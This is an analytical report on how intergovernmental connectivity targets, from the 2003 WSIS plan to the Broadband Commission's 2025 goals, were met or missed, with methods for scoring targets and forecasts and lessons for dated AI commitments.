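# How intergovernmental technology targets have turned out, and what that implies for AI commitments

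## What technology targets are and how to score them

An intergovernmental technology target is a stated level of some outcome, such as the share of people who use the internet, that governments or an international body want the world to reach by a set date. Governments adopted ten such targets in 2003 at the World Summit on the Information Society, a United Nations conference in Geneva, with a deadline of 2015, and several more sets followed. Most concern information and communication technology (ICT), which covers telephones, computers, the internet and broadcasting. The main source of statistics on them is the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technologies. Most of the deadlines have passed, so anyone can compare the targets with what happened. The results are now also relevant to artificial intelligence, because governments and companies have made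 dated promises about it since 2023.

### Targets, pledges and forecasts

A target sets a level and a date, but often leaves open who has to act. A pledge is a promise by a named government, company or other body to do or pay for something. A forecast is what its author expects to happen, whether or not anyone wants it. The three fail in different ways. If the target is for 60% of people to be online by a given year and 70% are, the target has been met, but a forecast of 60% was wrong by ten percentage points. A government can keep its pledge to pay for a network and the target can still be missed because few people sign up.

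The phrase "universal access by 2020" shows how easily a target, a pledge and a forecast can be confused. Its wording is close to that of target 9.c of the United Nations Sustainable Development Goals, adopted in 2015. Governments agreed to "strive to provide universal and affordable access to the Internet" by 2020 in the least developed countries, a UN list of the poorest countries. The level and the date make this a target. "Provide" suggests a pledge, although "strive" reduces it to a promise of effort, and the sentence mentions no particular government or funding. A phone company or aid agency making plans in 2016 could also have read it as the world's governments' forecast of internet access in these countries in 2020.

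The word "should" is similarly ambiguous, since it can express a duty, a wish or an expectation. Under ITU's *Connect 2020 Agenda for global telecommunication/information and communication technology development* (2014), 60% of the world's people "should be using the Internet by 2020". ITU treated this as a duty in its announcement, *International community commits to Global ICT Agenda for 2020* (2014), which describes the same targets as ones that member states "have committed to achieve". In the resolution itself, the states only endorsed the targets and invited everyone else to help.

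That resolution also contains two very different kinds of commitment. It requires ITU's Secretary-General to send the organisation's Council a progress report every year, which is an output commitment, a promise of something the promiser can produce alone, such as a report, a plan or a new body. Getting 60% of the world online is an outcome commitment, since it depends on what operators build, what regulators allow, what people earn and whether they want the service. A body can meet every output commitment and still do poorly on outcomes, so a single count of "promises kept" that mixes the two is close to meaningless. Some of the best-known promises from the AI summits, such as company promises to publish a safety framework, are output commitments.

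### Who sets targets, and with what authority

The broadest targets come from UN summits and the General Assembly, where nearly every government takes part. Their declarations carry political weight but, unlike treaties, create no legal duty. The text that contains the Sustainable Development Goals defines the targets as "aspirational and global" and leaves each government to set national targets to suit its circumstances. Governments also acknowledged in the text that they had no baseline data for several targets, meaning no value of the indicator when they set the target.

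Although ITU is founded on a treaty, its targets do not bind its member states. Those states, now 194, meet every four years in a Plenipotentiary Conference, ITU's highest body. In the 2014 resolution, the conference "instructs" ITU's officials and Council but only "invites" member states to contribute, supply data and report on progress. The 171 states present accepted the text unanimously, perhaps more readily because it required little of them.

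Advisory commissions have less authority still. ITU, UNESCO, the president of Rwanda and the businessman Carlos Slim founded the Broadband Commission in 2010. Its members, around 50 company heads, officials and experts, could only make recommendations, and the commission called its goals "Broadband Advocacy Targets". In all these cases, a government that misses a target risks only some embarrassment.

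### Scoring a target

The simplest score is met or missed. It is easy to understand and throws away most of the information, because a target missed by a hair counts the same as one that nobody came near. Two further measures recover some of what is lost. One is the share of the gap closed:

share of the gap closed = (actual − baseline) / (target − baseline)

The other is the delay, the number of years between the deadline and the year the world reached the level. If the world has not yet reached the level, the delay so far is a minimum.

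In a hypothetical country, 40% of people use the internet in 2010, and the government sets a target of 60% by 2020. The figure is 50% in 2020 and reaches 60% in 2024. The country missed the target, closed (50 − 40) / (60 − 40) = 50% of the gap by the deadline, and reached it four years late.

None of this shows whether the target was hard. For that one needs a trend test, which asks whether the target lay above or below the path already under way when governments set it. In the invented country the target required growth of two percentage points a year, and actual growth was one point a year. What to make of that depends on the years before 2010:

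| Growth before 2010 | Old path extended to 2020 | Target compared with that path | Growth after 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points a year | 45% | 15 points above | Doubled |
| 1 point a year | 50% | 10 points above | Unchanged |
| 2 points a year | 60% | On the path | Halved |

Every row has the same verdict, share of the gap and delay. But the country in the top row sped up and fell short of a very ambitious target, while the country in the bottom row slowed down and missed a target it was already on course to meet.

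Real targets differ just as much. ITU's member states set a target of having 20% of people in the least developed countries using the internet by 2020. Less than a year later, the UN General Assembly chose universal access for the same countries by the same date. According to the United Nations' *Internet usage* (2023), a table in its statistical yearbook, the share of people online in those countries rose from 10.7% in 2015 to 27.6% in 2020. By that measure, they comfortably exceeded ITU's target but fell far short of the General Assembly's.

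Nobody can calculate the share of the gap closed without a baseline, and when the gap is small, a minor revision to the baseline can change the score greatly. A rise from 57% to 59% towards a target of 60% closes two thirds of the gap, but if statisticians later revise the baseline to 59%, the score drops to zero. Starting points also affect scores. The economist William Easterly complained that the UN's goal of universal primary schooling was bound to make African countries look like failures, since they began so far from 100%. Measuring the share of the gap closed reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. A country that goes from 30% to 60% towards a target of 100% closes 43% of its gap, while one that goes from 90% to 96% closes 60%.

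The trend test can also mislead, because new technologies tend to spread slowly, then quickly, then slowly again as the last users prove hard to reach. A straight line drawn through the early years will make later growth look like an achievement, and one drawn through the fast years will make the eventual slowdown look like a failure. Even so, the test matches ITU's advice. ITU's *Conclusions and way forward*, the closing chapter of the final review of the 2003 summit's targets, recommends that future targets be ambitious but achievable, and that the people setting them look first at past and current trends.

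### Scoring a forecast

Forecasts need different tools. The best case is a forecaster who gives probabilities, because then one can check calibration, the match between how confident a forecaster is and how often the forecaster is right. Of all the events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives an 80% chance, about 80% happen. The usual summary measure is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. For each forecast, take the stated probability, subtract 1 if the event happened or 0 if it did not, and square the result; the score is the average over all forecasts, and lower is better. For a forecast of 80%:

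- the event happens: (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04
- the event does not happen: (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64

Someone who says 80% five times and is right four times has an average score of 0.16. Someone who says 80% twice and is right once averages 0.34, which is worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. The score also depends on how well a forecaster tells likely events from unlikely ones, so it does not measure calibration alone.

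International bodies seldom publish probabilities. They usually give a single number for a future year, sometimes with a condition attached. Without a stated confidence level to check, we can still measure bias, the tendency of forecasts to err in one direction. Subtracting the actual value from each forecast and averaging the differences, with their plus and minus signs kept, gives the bias. Errors scattered around zero suggest bad luck or poor information, while errors that nearly all have the same sign suggest a systematic cause, such as optimism or a habit of extending recent growth.

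ITU's final review estimated that almost 40% of the world's population used the internet in 2013 and forecast close to 50% by the end of 2014 if earlier growth continued. The UN's 2023 yearbook gives 40.0% for 2015, so the forecast was about ten points too high even with an extra year. Together, the 2013 and 2015 figures would mean that growth almost stopped for two years. It is much more likely that ITU later lowered its estimates for the earlier period, so some of the error probably comes from the statistics and not the forecast.

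### How the data can change a verdict

The number of internet users worldwide is an estimate. ITU (2025) explains that relatively few countries run household surveys of internet use, mainly because of the cost, and that results can take two years or more to appear. ITU fills the gaps with models that use mobile broadband subscriptions, prices and national income. It estimates the latest year by extending each country's growth, taking into account other countries at a similar level. The first figure published for a target's deadline year is therefore largely a projection. Surveys also differ between countries. Germany's figures in the UN yearbook cover people aged 16 to 74, while several of Brazil's start at age ten. Some countries count anyone who went online in the past three months, and others use the past twelve.

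ITU revises its estimates for earlier years as better data arrive, and the changes can be large. It first estimated that 5.5 billion people were online in 2024, then raised that to 5.8 billion a year later. The revision of 300 million people, between 3% and 4% of the world's population, was larger than the growth from the revised 2024 figure to the first estimate for 2025, 6.0 billion. Comparing the two first estimates would show half a billion new users in a year, but most of that increase was due to the revision. ITU (2026) has since raised the 2025 figure to 6.1 billion and estimates 6.3 billion for 2026.

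Changes of that size can easily reverse the judgement of whether a target was met. According to the UN's 2023 yearbook, 59.6% of the world's people used the internet in 2020, which missed ITU's 60% target by less than half a point. India's figure in the same table jumps from an estimated 29.5% in 2019 to 43.4% in 2020. Because India has nearly 18% of the world's people, its jump accounts for about 2.5 of the 5.9 points by which the global figure rose that year, and part of it may reflect better data rather than new users. It is sensible to take the baseline and the outcome from the same edition, name the edition, and treat a margin of a point or two as too close to call.

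The other trap is choosing an indicator, the statistic that stands in for the target's wording, that is much easier to satisfy than the wording itself. Mobile coverage is the obvious case, since ITU counts everyone who lives within range of a signal, whether or not they use it. ITU's *Facts and Figures 2020* (2020) used mobile broadband coverage to assess the goal of universal and affordable access in the least developed countries, and found that about a quarter of people there had no network. By that measure the goal looked about three quarters achieved, but only 27.6% of people were online, as already mentioned. Much of the difference is the usage gap, people who have a signal but do not use the internet, as opposed to the coverage gap, people with no mobile broadband signal where they live. Neither coverage nor use shows whether access is affordable, which requires price data.

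### Targets as a way to mobilise effort

Many people who have worked on UN goals would object to most of this scoring. Fukuda-Parr and Greenstein (2010) argued in *How Should MDG Implementation Be Measured* that the Millennium Development Goals, the UN's goals for 2015, should be read as political commitments that set priorities, not as planning targets. They cite Jan Vandemoortele, co-chair of the UN group that put the goals together, who wrote that the goals were meant to push countries towards faster progress. On this view, a target that everyone is sure to meet is too low, and a country can miss a target and still do extremely well. Even the economist Michael Clemens, a critic who thought several of the goals were impossible from the start, credited them with helping to reverse a decline in aid.

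The argument is a good reason not to read every miss as a broken promise, but a weaker reason to ignore the dates, because the UN constantly judges progress against them. In *Progress towards the Sustainable Development Goals* (2023), the Secretary-General found many of the goals "moderately to severely off track", which makes sense only if the deadline is a standard. Fukuda-Parr and Greenstein themselves complain that UN and World Bank reports are almost entirely about whether goals will be met on time.

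If a target is meant to speed up progress, it should be scored on whether progress sped up. In *How Should MDG Success and Failure be Judged*, Fukuda-Parr, Greenstein and Stewart (2013) treat the pace of progress as the right criterion for judging countries on the Millennium Development Goals (MDGs). For each country and indicator, they took a value from around 1990, one from 2000 to 2003 and the latest available, then checked whether the average yearly change was greater in the later period. Only five of 24 indicators improved faster in at least half of the countries. Access to safe drinking water, which the UN presented as a success, improved in 78% of countries but sped up in only 34%. The least developed countries did better, with at least half of them speeding up on 13 of the 24 indicators.

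This test needs care when applied to technology. The Millennium goals had indicators for telephone lines, mobile subscriptions and internet users, but the 2010 results do not include them. If they had, many poor countries would probably have shown acceleration simply because mobile phone use was starting to grow quickly, with or without a UN goal. The opposite happens when an indicator has little room left to improve. Child mortality, for example, fell in 96% of countries, but the fall sped up in only 32%. A before-and-after comparison also cannot show what would have happened if governments had set no goal.

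A more direct check is whether the target drew the attention and money it was meant to draw. ITU's final review names these as the benefits of having targets, and concludes that the 2003 summit's targets did not fully deliver them, because few policy-makers knew about the targets before 2010 and nobody had been monitoring them. Ministries, companies and aid agencies also plan around a target's date, so they can use a record of past delays even if no one meant the date as a prediction. If targets of a certain kind are usually met five years late, a planner can add five years.

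## The ten connectivity targets of the World Summit on the Information Society, 2003 to 2015

The World Summit on the Information Society met twice, in Geneva in 2003 and in Tunis in 2005. Governments had already promised, in the Millennium Declaration of 2000, to make the benefits of new technologies "available to all". By ITU's account, fewer than one person in fifteen used the internet at the time, and one in three had never made a phone call. Leaders and ministers from 176 countries came to Geneva, where they endorsed the World Summit on the Information Society's *Plan of Action* (2003). It contains ten targets for 2015:

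1. connect villages with ICT and set up community access points
2. connect universities, colleges and schools
3. connect scientific and research centres
4. connect public libraries, cultural centres, museums, post offices and archives
5. connect health centres and hospitals
6. connect all local and central government departments, and set up websites and email addresses for them
7. adapt all school curricula to the information society
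8. give all of the world's people access to television and radio
9. encourage content, and create the technical conditions, for all languages on the internet
10. bring ICT within reach of more than half the world's people

Only target 10 includes a figure. Targets 6 to 9 at least set a level by using the word "all". Targets 1 to 5 set no level, so a government that connected two villages could claim to have met target 1. The plan describes all ten as "indicative targets" that "may serve as global references", and leaves each country to set its own.

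### How the targets lost their dates

The wording was much firmer three months before the summit. The Universal Postal Union's *Draft Plan of Action* (2003), an early draft with comments from the UN's postal agency, gives a year for almost every item: all hospitals, universities and research centres by 2005, all public libraries by 2006, all villages by 2010, and all primary schools by 2015. Wireless networks were to reach 90% of the world's population by 2010 and everyone by 2015.

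The draft of 21 September (World Summit on the Information Society, 2003) kept the word "all" but put the years in square brackets, which UN drafts usually use to mark wording that governments have not yet agreed. Another draft three days later (World Summit on the Information Society, 2003) dropped the interim years, the wireless target and most uses of "all". By December negotiators had also weakened the tenth target. In September it called for more than half the world's people to be "ICT connected", but the final plan requires only that they have ICT "within their reach".

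The drafts include no reasons for these changes. Poorer countries probably could not accept dates such as 2005 for every hospital, which left them barely two years. But negotiators dropped the wireless target, which was easy to measure and well within reach, while keeping several that nobody knew how to measure. The wireless target would have been nearly on schedule, since mobile networks covered close to 90% of the world's population by 2010, according to ITU's *World Telecommunication/ICT Development Report 2010* (2010), the mid-term review of the summit's targets.

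ITU soon brought back the word "all", describing the targets in an account of the summit written before the Tunis meeting as "connecting all schools, villages, governments and hospitals" by 2015. In 2011 statisticians formally added "all" to the first five targets and the words "and make use of them" to the tenth, as ITU's *Target 10* (2014) explains. The official verdicts of 2014 are therefore based on a stricter standard than the one governments adopted. Under the original wording, mobile coverage for more than half the world's people would arguably have been enough to meet target 10, and the world had that well before 2015.

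### No measurement until 2010

ITU's *World Telecommunication Development Report 2003*, prepared for the summit, concluded that the world was "still a long way" from agreeing on a common set of indicators for access. Governments adopted the targets in Geneva anyway and set up no process to monitor them. The plan calls for international benchmarking, but the only indicators it mentions concern community connectivity and gender.

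After 2005 the UN system did plenty of reporting, nearly all of it about activities. UN agencies met every year to discuss each theme of the plan, the Secretary-General published an annual report, and ITU gathered several thousand projects in a database. But nobody compiled figures on how many of the world's schools or hospitals were online. The UN tracked progress on the Millennium Development Goals, which had the same deadline, much better because the General Assembly asked for yearly progress reports and an expert group began work on the indicators and data in 2002.

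Vague wording made progress harder to measure. Six of the targets use the word "connect", but the same *World Telecommunication/ICT Development Report* notes that this leaves open whether the connection is a telephone, a computer or the internet, who should have it, and what it should achieve. On the loosest reading, a hospital with one telephone line met target 5, and most hospitals probably had one before 2003. "Village" has no international definition, and few countries could say how many they had, so ITU measured rural areas instead. "Within their reach" was even harder to measure. A computer in a public library may be a short walk away for someone in a city, while the nearest internet café is many kilometres from a farm. Countries do not collect data on such distances, so ITU used subscriptions and household access as substitutes.

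In late 2009 ITU sent its member states a questionnaire on the ten targets. Only 48 countries replied, and each question got about 20 answers on average. Some of the missing data may have existed, because ITU had written to telecommunication ministries and regulators, who might not have known what their colleagues in health or culture were collecting. The results went into the 2010 mid-term review, the first global assessment of the targets. A list of 52 indicators followed in 2011, but there was no full questionnaire until 2013, ten years after the summit and two years before the deadline.

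### The verdicts of 2014

The last official assessment is the Partnership on Measuring ICT for Development's *Final WSIS Targets Review* (2014), whose title uses the summit's initials. The Partnership is a group of UN agencies and other international bodies, and ITU coordinated the work. It came out in June 2014, a year and a half before the deadline, so most of its figures are for 2012 or 2013. Few of its verdicts amount to a clear pass or fail:

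| Target | Verdict | Main findings | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Villages | Significant but unequal progress | Mobile signal on track, internet far behind | Scarce for the poorest countries |
| 2. Schools | Good progress, large differences | Internet in nearly all schools in rich countries, low levels in many others | Few countries for radio and television |
| 3. Research centres | Significant progress, not achieved | Broadband usually in 100% of centres where data exist | Partial |
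| 4. Libraries, museums, post offices, archives | Mixed | Broadband more common than websites, little digitised | 19 to 74 countries, depending on the indicator |
| 5. Health | Good for hospitals, less so for health centres | Almost 80% of responding countries had at least three quarters of hospitals online; 65% had as many health centres online | Severe shortage; none on patient records |
| 6. Government | Uneven | Every central government had a website; 70% of countries had a single portal in 2012, against 26% in 2003 | Good for websites, very limited for the rest |
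| 7. Curricula | Mixed | In most countries under 10% of teachers had training to teach basic computer skills | Partial |
| 8. Television and radio | Good progress, not universal | Television in about 80% of households worldwide, 35% in the least developed countries | Global estimates for television |
| 9. Languages | Good progress | English fell from 46% of Wikipedia articles in 2003 to 15% in 2013 | Nothing reliable on users' languages |
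| 10. Half the world | Achieved for mobile phones, not for the internet | 96 mobile subscriptions per 100 people; 39% of people online | Subscriptions from 90% of countries, internet use from 39% |

"Good progress" is a generous description of some of these results. Television reached barely a third of households in the poorest countries, although the target's original text said "all of the world's population". ITU's *World Summit on the Information Society up for ten-year review* (2014), the announcement that accompanied the review, reported that fewer than 10% of schools in many of the poorest countries had internet access. The trade website TelecomTV complained in *As the latest WSIS meeting closes* that the 251-page outcome document of that month's conference had no one-page summary of successes and failures.

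The figures probably overstate how well the targets were met. ITU acknowledged that well-connected countries were more likely to have data and to answer the questionnaire, and the least developed countries are missing from most of the indicators. So for at least half of the targets, the results apply only to the countries that replied.

### Villages

Rural mobile coverage grew quickly at first. According to the mid-term review, 40% of the world's rural population had a mobile signal in 2003 and almost 75% had one at the end of 2008. In Africa, the share rose from 20% to just over 50%. If the target is 100%, the world closed nearly 60% of the gap in five of the twelve years. Coverage rose by about seven percentage points a year, when five would have been enough to reach the target by 2015.

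At that pace every rural community would have had a signal by about 2012, but coverage took longer because the last places to get a network are the most remote and least profitable. In 2014 ITU still expected full rural coverage "by 2015", and only with 2G, the older networks built for calls and texts. UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, reported that mobile networks of any kind covered over 90% of the world's population in 2014, which could still leave several hundred million people without one.

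Telephones spread to rural households after mobile coverage did. In most of the countries with data, more than 70% of rural households had a phone, although most of the least developed countries did not collect the figure. Internet access among rural households in developing countries was extremely low, which ITU's mid-term review attributed to a lack of electricity and the price of computers and connections. In 2014 ITU concluded that the world had not met target 1 for telephones and was unlikely to meet it for the internet.

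People in 2003 had hoped for internet access, not just a phone signal. The day after the summit, the Mail & Guardian's *All villages can have Internet by 2015, experts say* (2003) reported a plan by experts from UN agencies and the World Bank to connect every village in the world to the internet. Household figures cannot show whether this happened, because one connected school or post office would have been enough for a whole village. The community access points in the second half of the target were meant to provide these shared connections, and nobody has a global count of them.

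### Libraries, museums, post offices and archives

In 2010 ITU thought that target 4 was attainable by 2015 "with the right policy focus". It reasoned, sensibly, that there are far fewer libraries and museums than households or schools, and that connecting them is relatively cheap. By 2014 there was no way to tell whether the prediction was coming true.

Thirty countries, about 15% of the UN's members, supplied data on broadband in public libraries. All or nearly all libraries had it in almost half of these countries, so ITU could confirm the library target in perhaps 14 countries. Half of the 25 countries with data on museums were also at or near full coverage. National archives did best, since almost all of the 22 countries with data had both broadband and a website for every archive. But countries that can supply detailed data on their archives are unlikely to be typical of the world.

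The sample was largest for post offices, at 74 countries, probably because the Universal Postal Union already gathers statistics from its members. ITU noticed that, in general, few countries have a figure that no international agency routinely collects. Post offices also had the worst result, as at least 90% of them had broadband in only a fifth of the 74 countries. Post offices may really have been further behind than libraries, but a broader group of countries would lower the average for libraries too.

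The original target included cultural centres, but the final review does not mention them. In 2009, only nine countries could report how many of their cultural centres were online. The statisticians added digitisation, which was not in the 2003 wording. In most of the 19 countries with data, archives had digitised less than 5% of their holdings.

### Internet use by half the world

Target 10 is the only one to which all the measures from the previous section apply. About one person in eight (12.5%) used the internet in 2003, and ITU's estimate for 2013 was 39%. With two years left, the world had closed (39 − 12.5) / (50 − 12.5) = 71% of the gap to 50%. The UN's 2023 yearbook gives 40.0% for 2015, which would mean only 73% of the gap was closed by the deadline, although that calculation mixes two editions of the data.

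The target was fairly ambitious. In 2000, fewer than 400 million of some 6 billion people used the internet, roughly 6.5%, so the share grew by about two percentage points a year before the summit. At that rate, it would have reached 36% or 37% in 2015. It actually grew by about 2.3 points a year after the summit, a little faster than before but much slower than the slightly more than three points needed to reach 50%. The earlier rate is based on only three years, and some acceleration was likely in any case because the technology was still young.

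The share of people online also varied widely by region. Europe reached 50% by 2009. By 2013 Europe was at 72%, the Americas at 61%, Asia at 32% and Africa at 21%. In the least developed countries, about one person in twelve was online.

As the deadline approached, ITU published three different outlooks in the same review. The most optimistic, in the conclusions, was that internet use would be close to 50% by the end of 2014 if it kept growing at 3% a year. This is an arithmetic error, since 39% plus three points is 42%. In the chapter on target 10, ITU added six points for 2014 and 2015 together, which gives 45%, and said the target would then be "close to being achieved". Later in that chapter, it judged that the world was unlikely to reach the target.

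The last of these was right. The 45% figure was five points too high for 2015, and the slip accounts for about eight of the ten points by which the most optimistic forecast missed. The slip matters because the mistaken figure appears in the review's conclusions, the part busy officials were most likely to read.

The world reached 50% between 2016 and 2019. The yearbook's figures imply 53.7% for 2019. If growth from the 2015 level was steady, the world would have passed 50% in 2018, about three years late.

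### Mobile phones

In 2003 there were about 22 mobile subscriptions for every 100 people in the world, and 14 in developing countries. The global figure passed 50 by 2008, seven years before the deadline, and reached 96 in 2013, or 6.8 billion subscriptions for 7.1 billion people. In the least developed countries, it rose from 2 to 51. ITU called this "the fastest growth in any technology in human history" and said it was much faster than anyone had anticipated.

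That judgement came afterwards, and neither the plan nor the September drafts contain a forecast of mobile subscriptions to check it against. The target itself is indirect evidence, because governments would hardly have allowed twelve years to reach half the world if they had expected one technology to do it in five. But the early draft's target of 90% wireless coverage by 2010 suggests that some people in the negotiations expected networks to spread quickly. They probably underestimated how many poor people would find the money for a phone.

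Subscription counts also overstate how many people have a phone. Many users have two SIM cards to get better coverage or cheaper calls, and some subscriptions are no longer in use. Panama had 187 subscriptions per 100 people, yet almost a quarter of people there did not use a mobile phone. In its report on 2014, UNCTAD estimated that almost 50% of the world's people were subscribers, although there were nearly as many subscriptions as people. Counted by subscribers, the world was only just reaching the target in 2014 and had not passed it in 2008.

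Counting subscribers, however, understates access, because families and neighbours share phones. In Malawi there were 26 subscriptions per 100 people in 2011, while 36% of households had a telephone. In all 44 countries with survey data on use, more than half the population used a mobile phone, and in half of those countries more than 90% did. Few of the poorest countries had such data. The world very probably met target 10 for mobile phones before 2015, but by a smaller margin than the subscription figures suggest.

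ITU attributed the success mainly to competition between phone companies, low prices and lighter regulation. Internet access cost more, the international bandwidth it relied on was scarce and expensive in many developing countries, and it required more reading and computer skills than a phone call. The summit's targets were little known before 2010, so they can hardly have contributed much to either result.

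### Advice for later targets

At the end of the final review, ITU recommended that the next set of targets be concrete, measurable and realistic about trends. It also recommended that statisticians help to write them, which had not happened in 2003. It wanted one international organisation to be responsible for each indicator, and a monitoring process agreed from the start. It advised that targets also cover the quality of access and the differences between groups, such as men and women, and concentrate on areas that governments have the means to influence.

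Most of this advice follows from what went wrong. The advice to look at past trends is less straightforward, because a cautious official extending the trend in mobile subscriptions from 2003 would probably have set a target much too low. ITU's answer was to use shorter periods and revise ICT targets "possibly every five years". Governments could then have replaced a target on phones with one on broadband around 2008. They could also lower any target they were about to miss, so a revised target needs to be published next to the old one.

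In 2015, governments gave themselves five years to provide universal internet access in the least developed countries. This target was consistent with the advice to set shorter periods, but not with the advice to be realistic.

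## The Broadband Commission's goals for 2015 and 2025

The Broadband Commission's goals came closer to the kind of target that ITU would recommend in 2014. Nearly all of them had a figure and a date, and the Commission published a progress report every year. ITU and UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, launched the Commission in 2010. At the time, many governments were counting on broadband to help their economies recover from the financial crisis, according to the two agencies' report *The State of Broadband* (2025). About a third of the Commission's 47 members in June 2025 came from companies that sell phone services, satellite services or network equipment, including Vodacom, Orange, Verizon, Ericsson and Huawei. Most of the others were ministers, regulators or the heads of UN agencies and industry bodies.

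Some members could do a lot to help meet the targets, since they set phone prices or decided where to build networks. But the wording of the targets doesn't specify who should act. They were "ambitious and aspirational goals" and a guide for policy, according to the Broadband Commission's *Achieving the 2025 Advocacy Targets*, so no member broke a promise when the world missed one. Many members also had a commercial reason to aim high, because more internet users meant more customers.

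### The goals for 2015

In 2011 the Broadband Commission set four targets, all for 2015. The results here are rounded estimates from that year:

| Target for 2015 | Result |
|---|---|
| Every country has a national broadband plan, or includes broadband in its rules on universal service | Just under 150 countries had a plan |
| Basic broadband costs less than 5% of average monthly income in developing countries | Most countries with data were below 5%, but many of the poorest were far above it |
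| 40% of households in developing countries have internet access | 34% |
| 60% of the world's people are online, 50% in developing countries and 15% in the least developed countries | 43%, 35% and under 10% |

The world met none of the four targets in full. It came fairly close to the household target, but the target for internet users was out of reach from the start. A straight line between the figures for 2003 and 2015 puts world internet use at about 31% in 2011. Reaching 60% by 2015 required growth of more than seven percentage points a year, about three times the actual rate over that period. On the UN yearbook's lower figure of 40.0% for 2015, the world closed about 30% of the gap to the target.

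ITU's *Statistics* page gives 60% for 2020, so the world reached the Commission's target five years late. The least developed countries had a much lower target of 15%. If growth was steady between the yearbook's figures for 2015 and 2020, they passed it in 2017, two years late.

The Commission was better at forecasting than at setting targets. In its 2015 annual report, it forecast that global internet use would reach 60% only around 2021, about a year later than it did. Use grew by nearly three points a year after 2020, so the 2021 figure was probably about 63%. That makes the forecast about three points too low, whereas the target for 2015 had been 20 points too high.

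Some of that accuracy was luck. The forecast started from an estimated 43% in 2015 and needed growth of just under three points a year to reach 60% in 2021. The real starting point was about three points lower, but growth up to 2020 was almost four points a year, so the two errors largely cancelled out. The pandemic probably also pushed some people online sooner. The Commission had four more years of data when it made the forecast than when it chose the target. Still, anyone planning a project in 2015 would have done much better to use the forecast than to assume that the missed target was about to be met. The 2011 target was unreasonable in its date rather than its level, since the same 60% was almost exactly right as ITU's target for 2020.

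### Seven targets for 2025

The Broadband Commission added a goal on equality between men and women in 2013 and expanded the list to seven targets in 2018, with a deadline of 2025. It dropped the household target and added targets for digital skills, digital payments and small businesses. It also made the old targets harder, lowering the limit on broadband prices from 5% of income to 2% and raising the target for internet users in the least developed countries from 15% to 35%.

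| Target for 2025 | Latest result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Every country has a funded broadband plan or strategy, or includes broadband in its universal service rules | 167 countries had a plan or similar document in 2024 | Missed |
| Basic broadband costs less than 2% of monthly income per person in low- and middle-income countries | About four in ten of these economies qualified in 2025 | Missed |
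| 75% of the world's people online, 65% in low- and middle-income countries, 35% in the least developed | 74%, about 69% and 34% in 2025 | One part met, two about a point short |
| 60% of young people and adults have basic digital skills | Data from at most 41 countries for any skill | Unknown |
| 40% of the world's people use digital financial services | 64% of people aged 15 and over in 2021 | Met |
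| Connectivity of small businesses improves by 50% in each sector | No global data | Unknown |
| Men and women are equal on all the other targets | 94 women online for every 100 men in 2026, allowing for population | Missed |

### Internet users

ITU estimated in November 2026 that 74% of the world's people were online in 2025 and 76% in 2026. The world therefore missed the global target of 75% by about one percentage point and reached it a year late. ITU's usual revisions can be that large, so a later edition could still show that the target was met on time.

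In their June 2025 review, ITU and UNESCO reported that 68% of the world's population was online in 2024, seven points below the target with one year left. An official who read it would have had good reason to expect a clear miss. A few months later, ITU's *Almost three-quarters of the population are online* (2025) raised the 2024 figure to 71%, which narrowed the gap to four points.

This target was much more realistic than the one for 2015. The UN yearbook's figures imply that internet use grew by about 3.4 percentage points a year from 2015 to 2019, and was near 50% when the Commission set the target in 2018. Growth at that rate would bring it to 74% in 2025, about one point below the target, and this is roughly what happened. Measured from 50%, the growth closed 96% of the gap to the target, although this calculation mixes two editions of the data.

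The goals may have achieved something, since growth continued at much the same pace even after half the world was online, when the usual slowdown could already have set in. But these figures show no sign that growth sped up, which is the purpose of an advocacy target.

The second part of the target, 65% in low- and middle-income countries, is harder to check. ITU and UNESCO gave 54% for 2024, far below the target, but that figure probably refers to lower-middle-income countries, a smaller group often abbreviated with the same initials. It cannot cover all low- and middle-income countries. With 93% of people online in high-income countries and 68% worldwide, for 54% to cover them all, high-income countries would have to hold about 36% of the world's population, roughly twice their real share.

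A better estimate is possible from ITU's figures for 2025. There were 6 billion people online and 2.2 billion offline. According to the IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *ITU’s Facts and Figures 2025 report*, 96% of the people offline lived in low- and middle-income countries, and 94% of people in high-income countries were online. The rest is arithmetic:

- People offline in low- and middle-income countries: 96% of 2.2 billion, or 2.1 billion.
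- People offline in high-income countries: the other 4%, or 0.09 billion. They are 6% of the population there, which makes that population about 1.5 billion.
- Population of low- and middle-income countries: 8.2 − 1.5 = 6.7 billion.
- Share online: (6.7 − 2.1) / 6.7 = 69%.

The inputs are rounded, so the true result could be anywhere from about 66% to 71%. Even the low end is above the 65% target, so the target was met. Large middle-income countries have most of the weight in this average, so the group could do well even though many of its poorest members did not.

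ITU estimated that 34% of people in the least developed countries were online in 2025, one point below the target. Its previous edition had put the figure at 35% in 2024, which would have met the target a year early. ITU reported that the number of users in these countries grew by 7.4% in 2025, so it must have lowered its 2024 estimate to about 32%. In the same edition, it raised its estimate for the world.

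The assessment of whether the least developed countries met their target may well change again. ITU put internet use in low-income countries at 32% for 2026, compared with 23% for 2025 in the previous edition. Real growth of nine points in a year is very unlikely, so most of the difference must come from revised estimates or changes in the group's membership. Many low-income countries are also least developed countries. If ITU revised the 2025 figure for the least developed countries upwards by even a fraction as much, they met their target on time.

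Another weakness of all three parts is that the indicator does not measure what the target describes. The Commission wanted people to use "broadband-Internet", but the figures count anyone who has used the internet in the past three months, from any location and on any device, according to the World Bank's *Individuals using the Internet (% of population)*. Someone who borrowed a phone once in that period to send a message over a slow connection counts the same as someone who works online all day. The share of people who regularly use a fast connection is certainly lower than 74%, but these data don't show how much lower.

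### What counts as affordable

To check the price target, ITU divides the price of a small monthly package by monthly gross national income (GNI) per capita, a country's average income per person. It uses one package for mobile data, which contained two gigabytes in 2024, and another for a fixed line. In a country where average income is $100 a month, a package has to cost less than $2 to meet the target.

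The June 2025 review shows how many verdicts this allows. In the introduction, ITU and UNESCO wrote that the world had achieved the target for mobile broadband. In the conclusions they called it "close to being achieved". In the chapter on prices they thought it "increasingly inevitable" that most of the 66 low- and middle-income economies still above the limit would miss it. The three statements use different yardsticks, and later figures give the same mixed result:

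| Reading | Result | Under 2%? |
|---|---|---|
| Global median, mobile data, 2025 | 1.4% of income | Yes |
| Global median, fixed line, 2025 | 2.5% | No |
| All economies, mobile data, 2025 | 130 of 205 | 63% of them |
| All economies, fixed line, 2025 | 88 of 195 | 45% of them |
| Low- and middle-income economies, either package, 2025 | 54 economies | About 40% of them |
| Median of the least developed countries, mobile data, 2026 | 6.1% | No |

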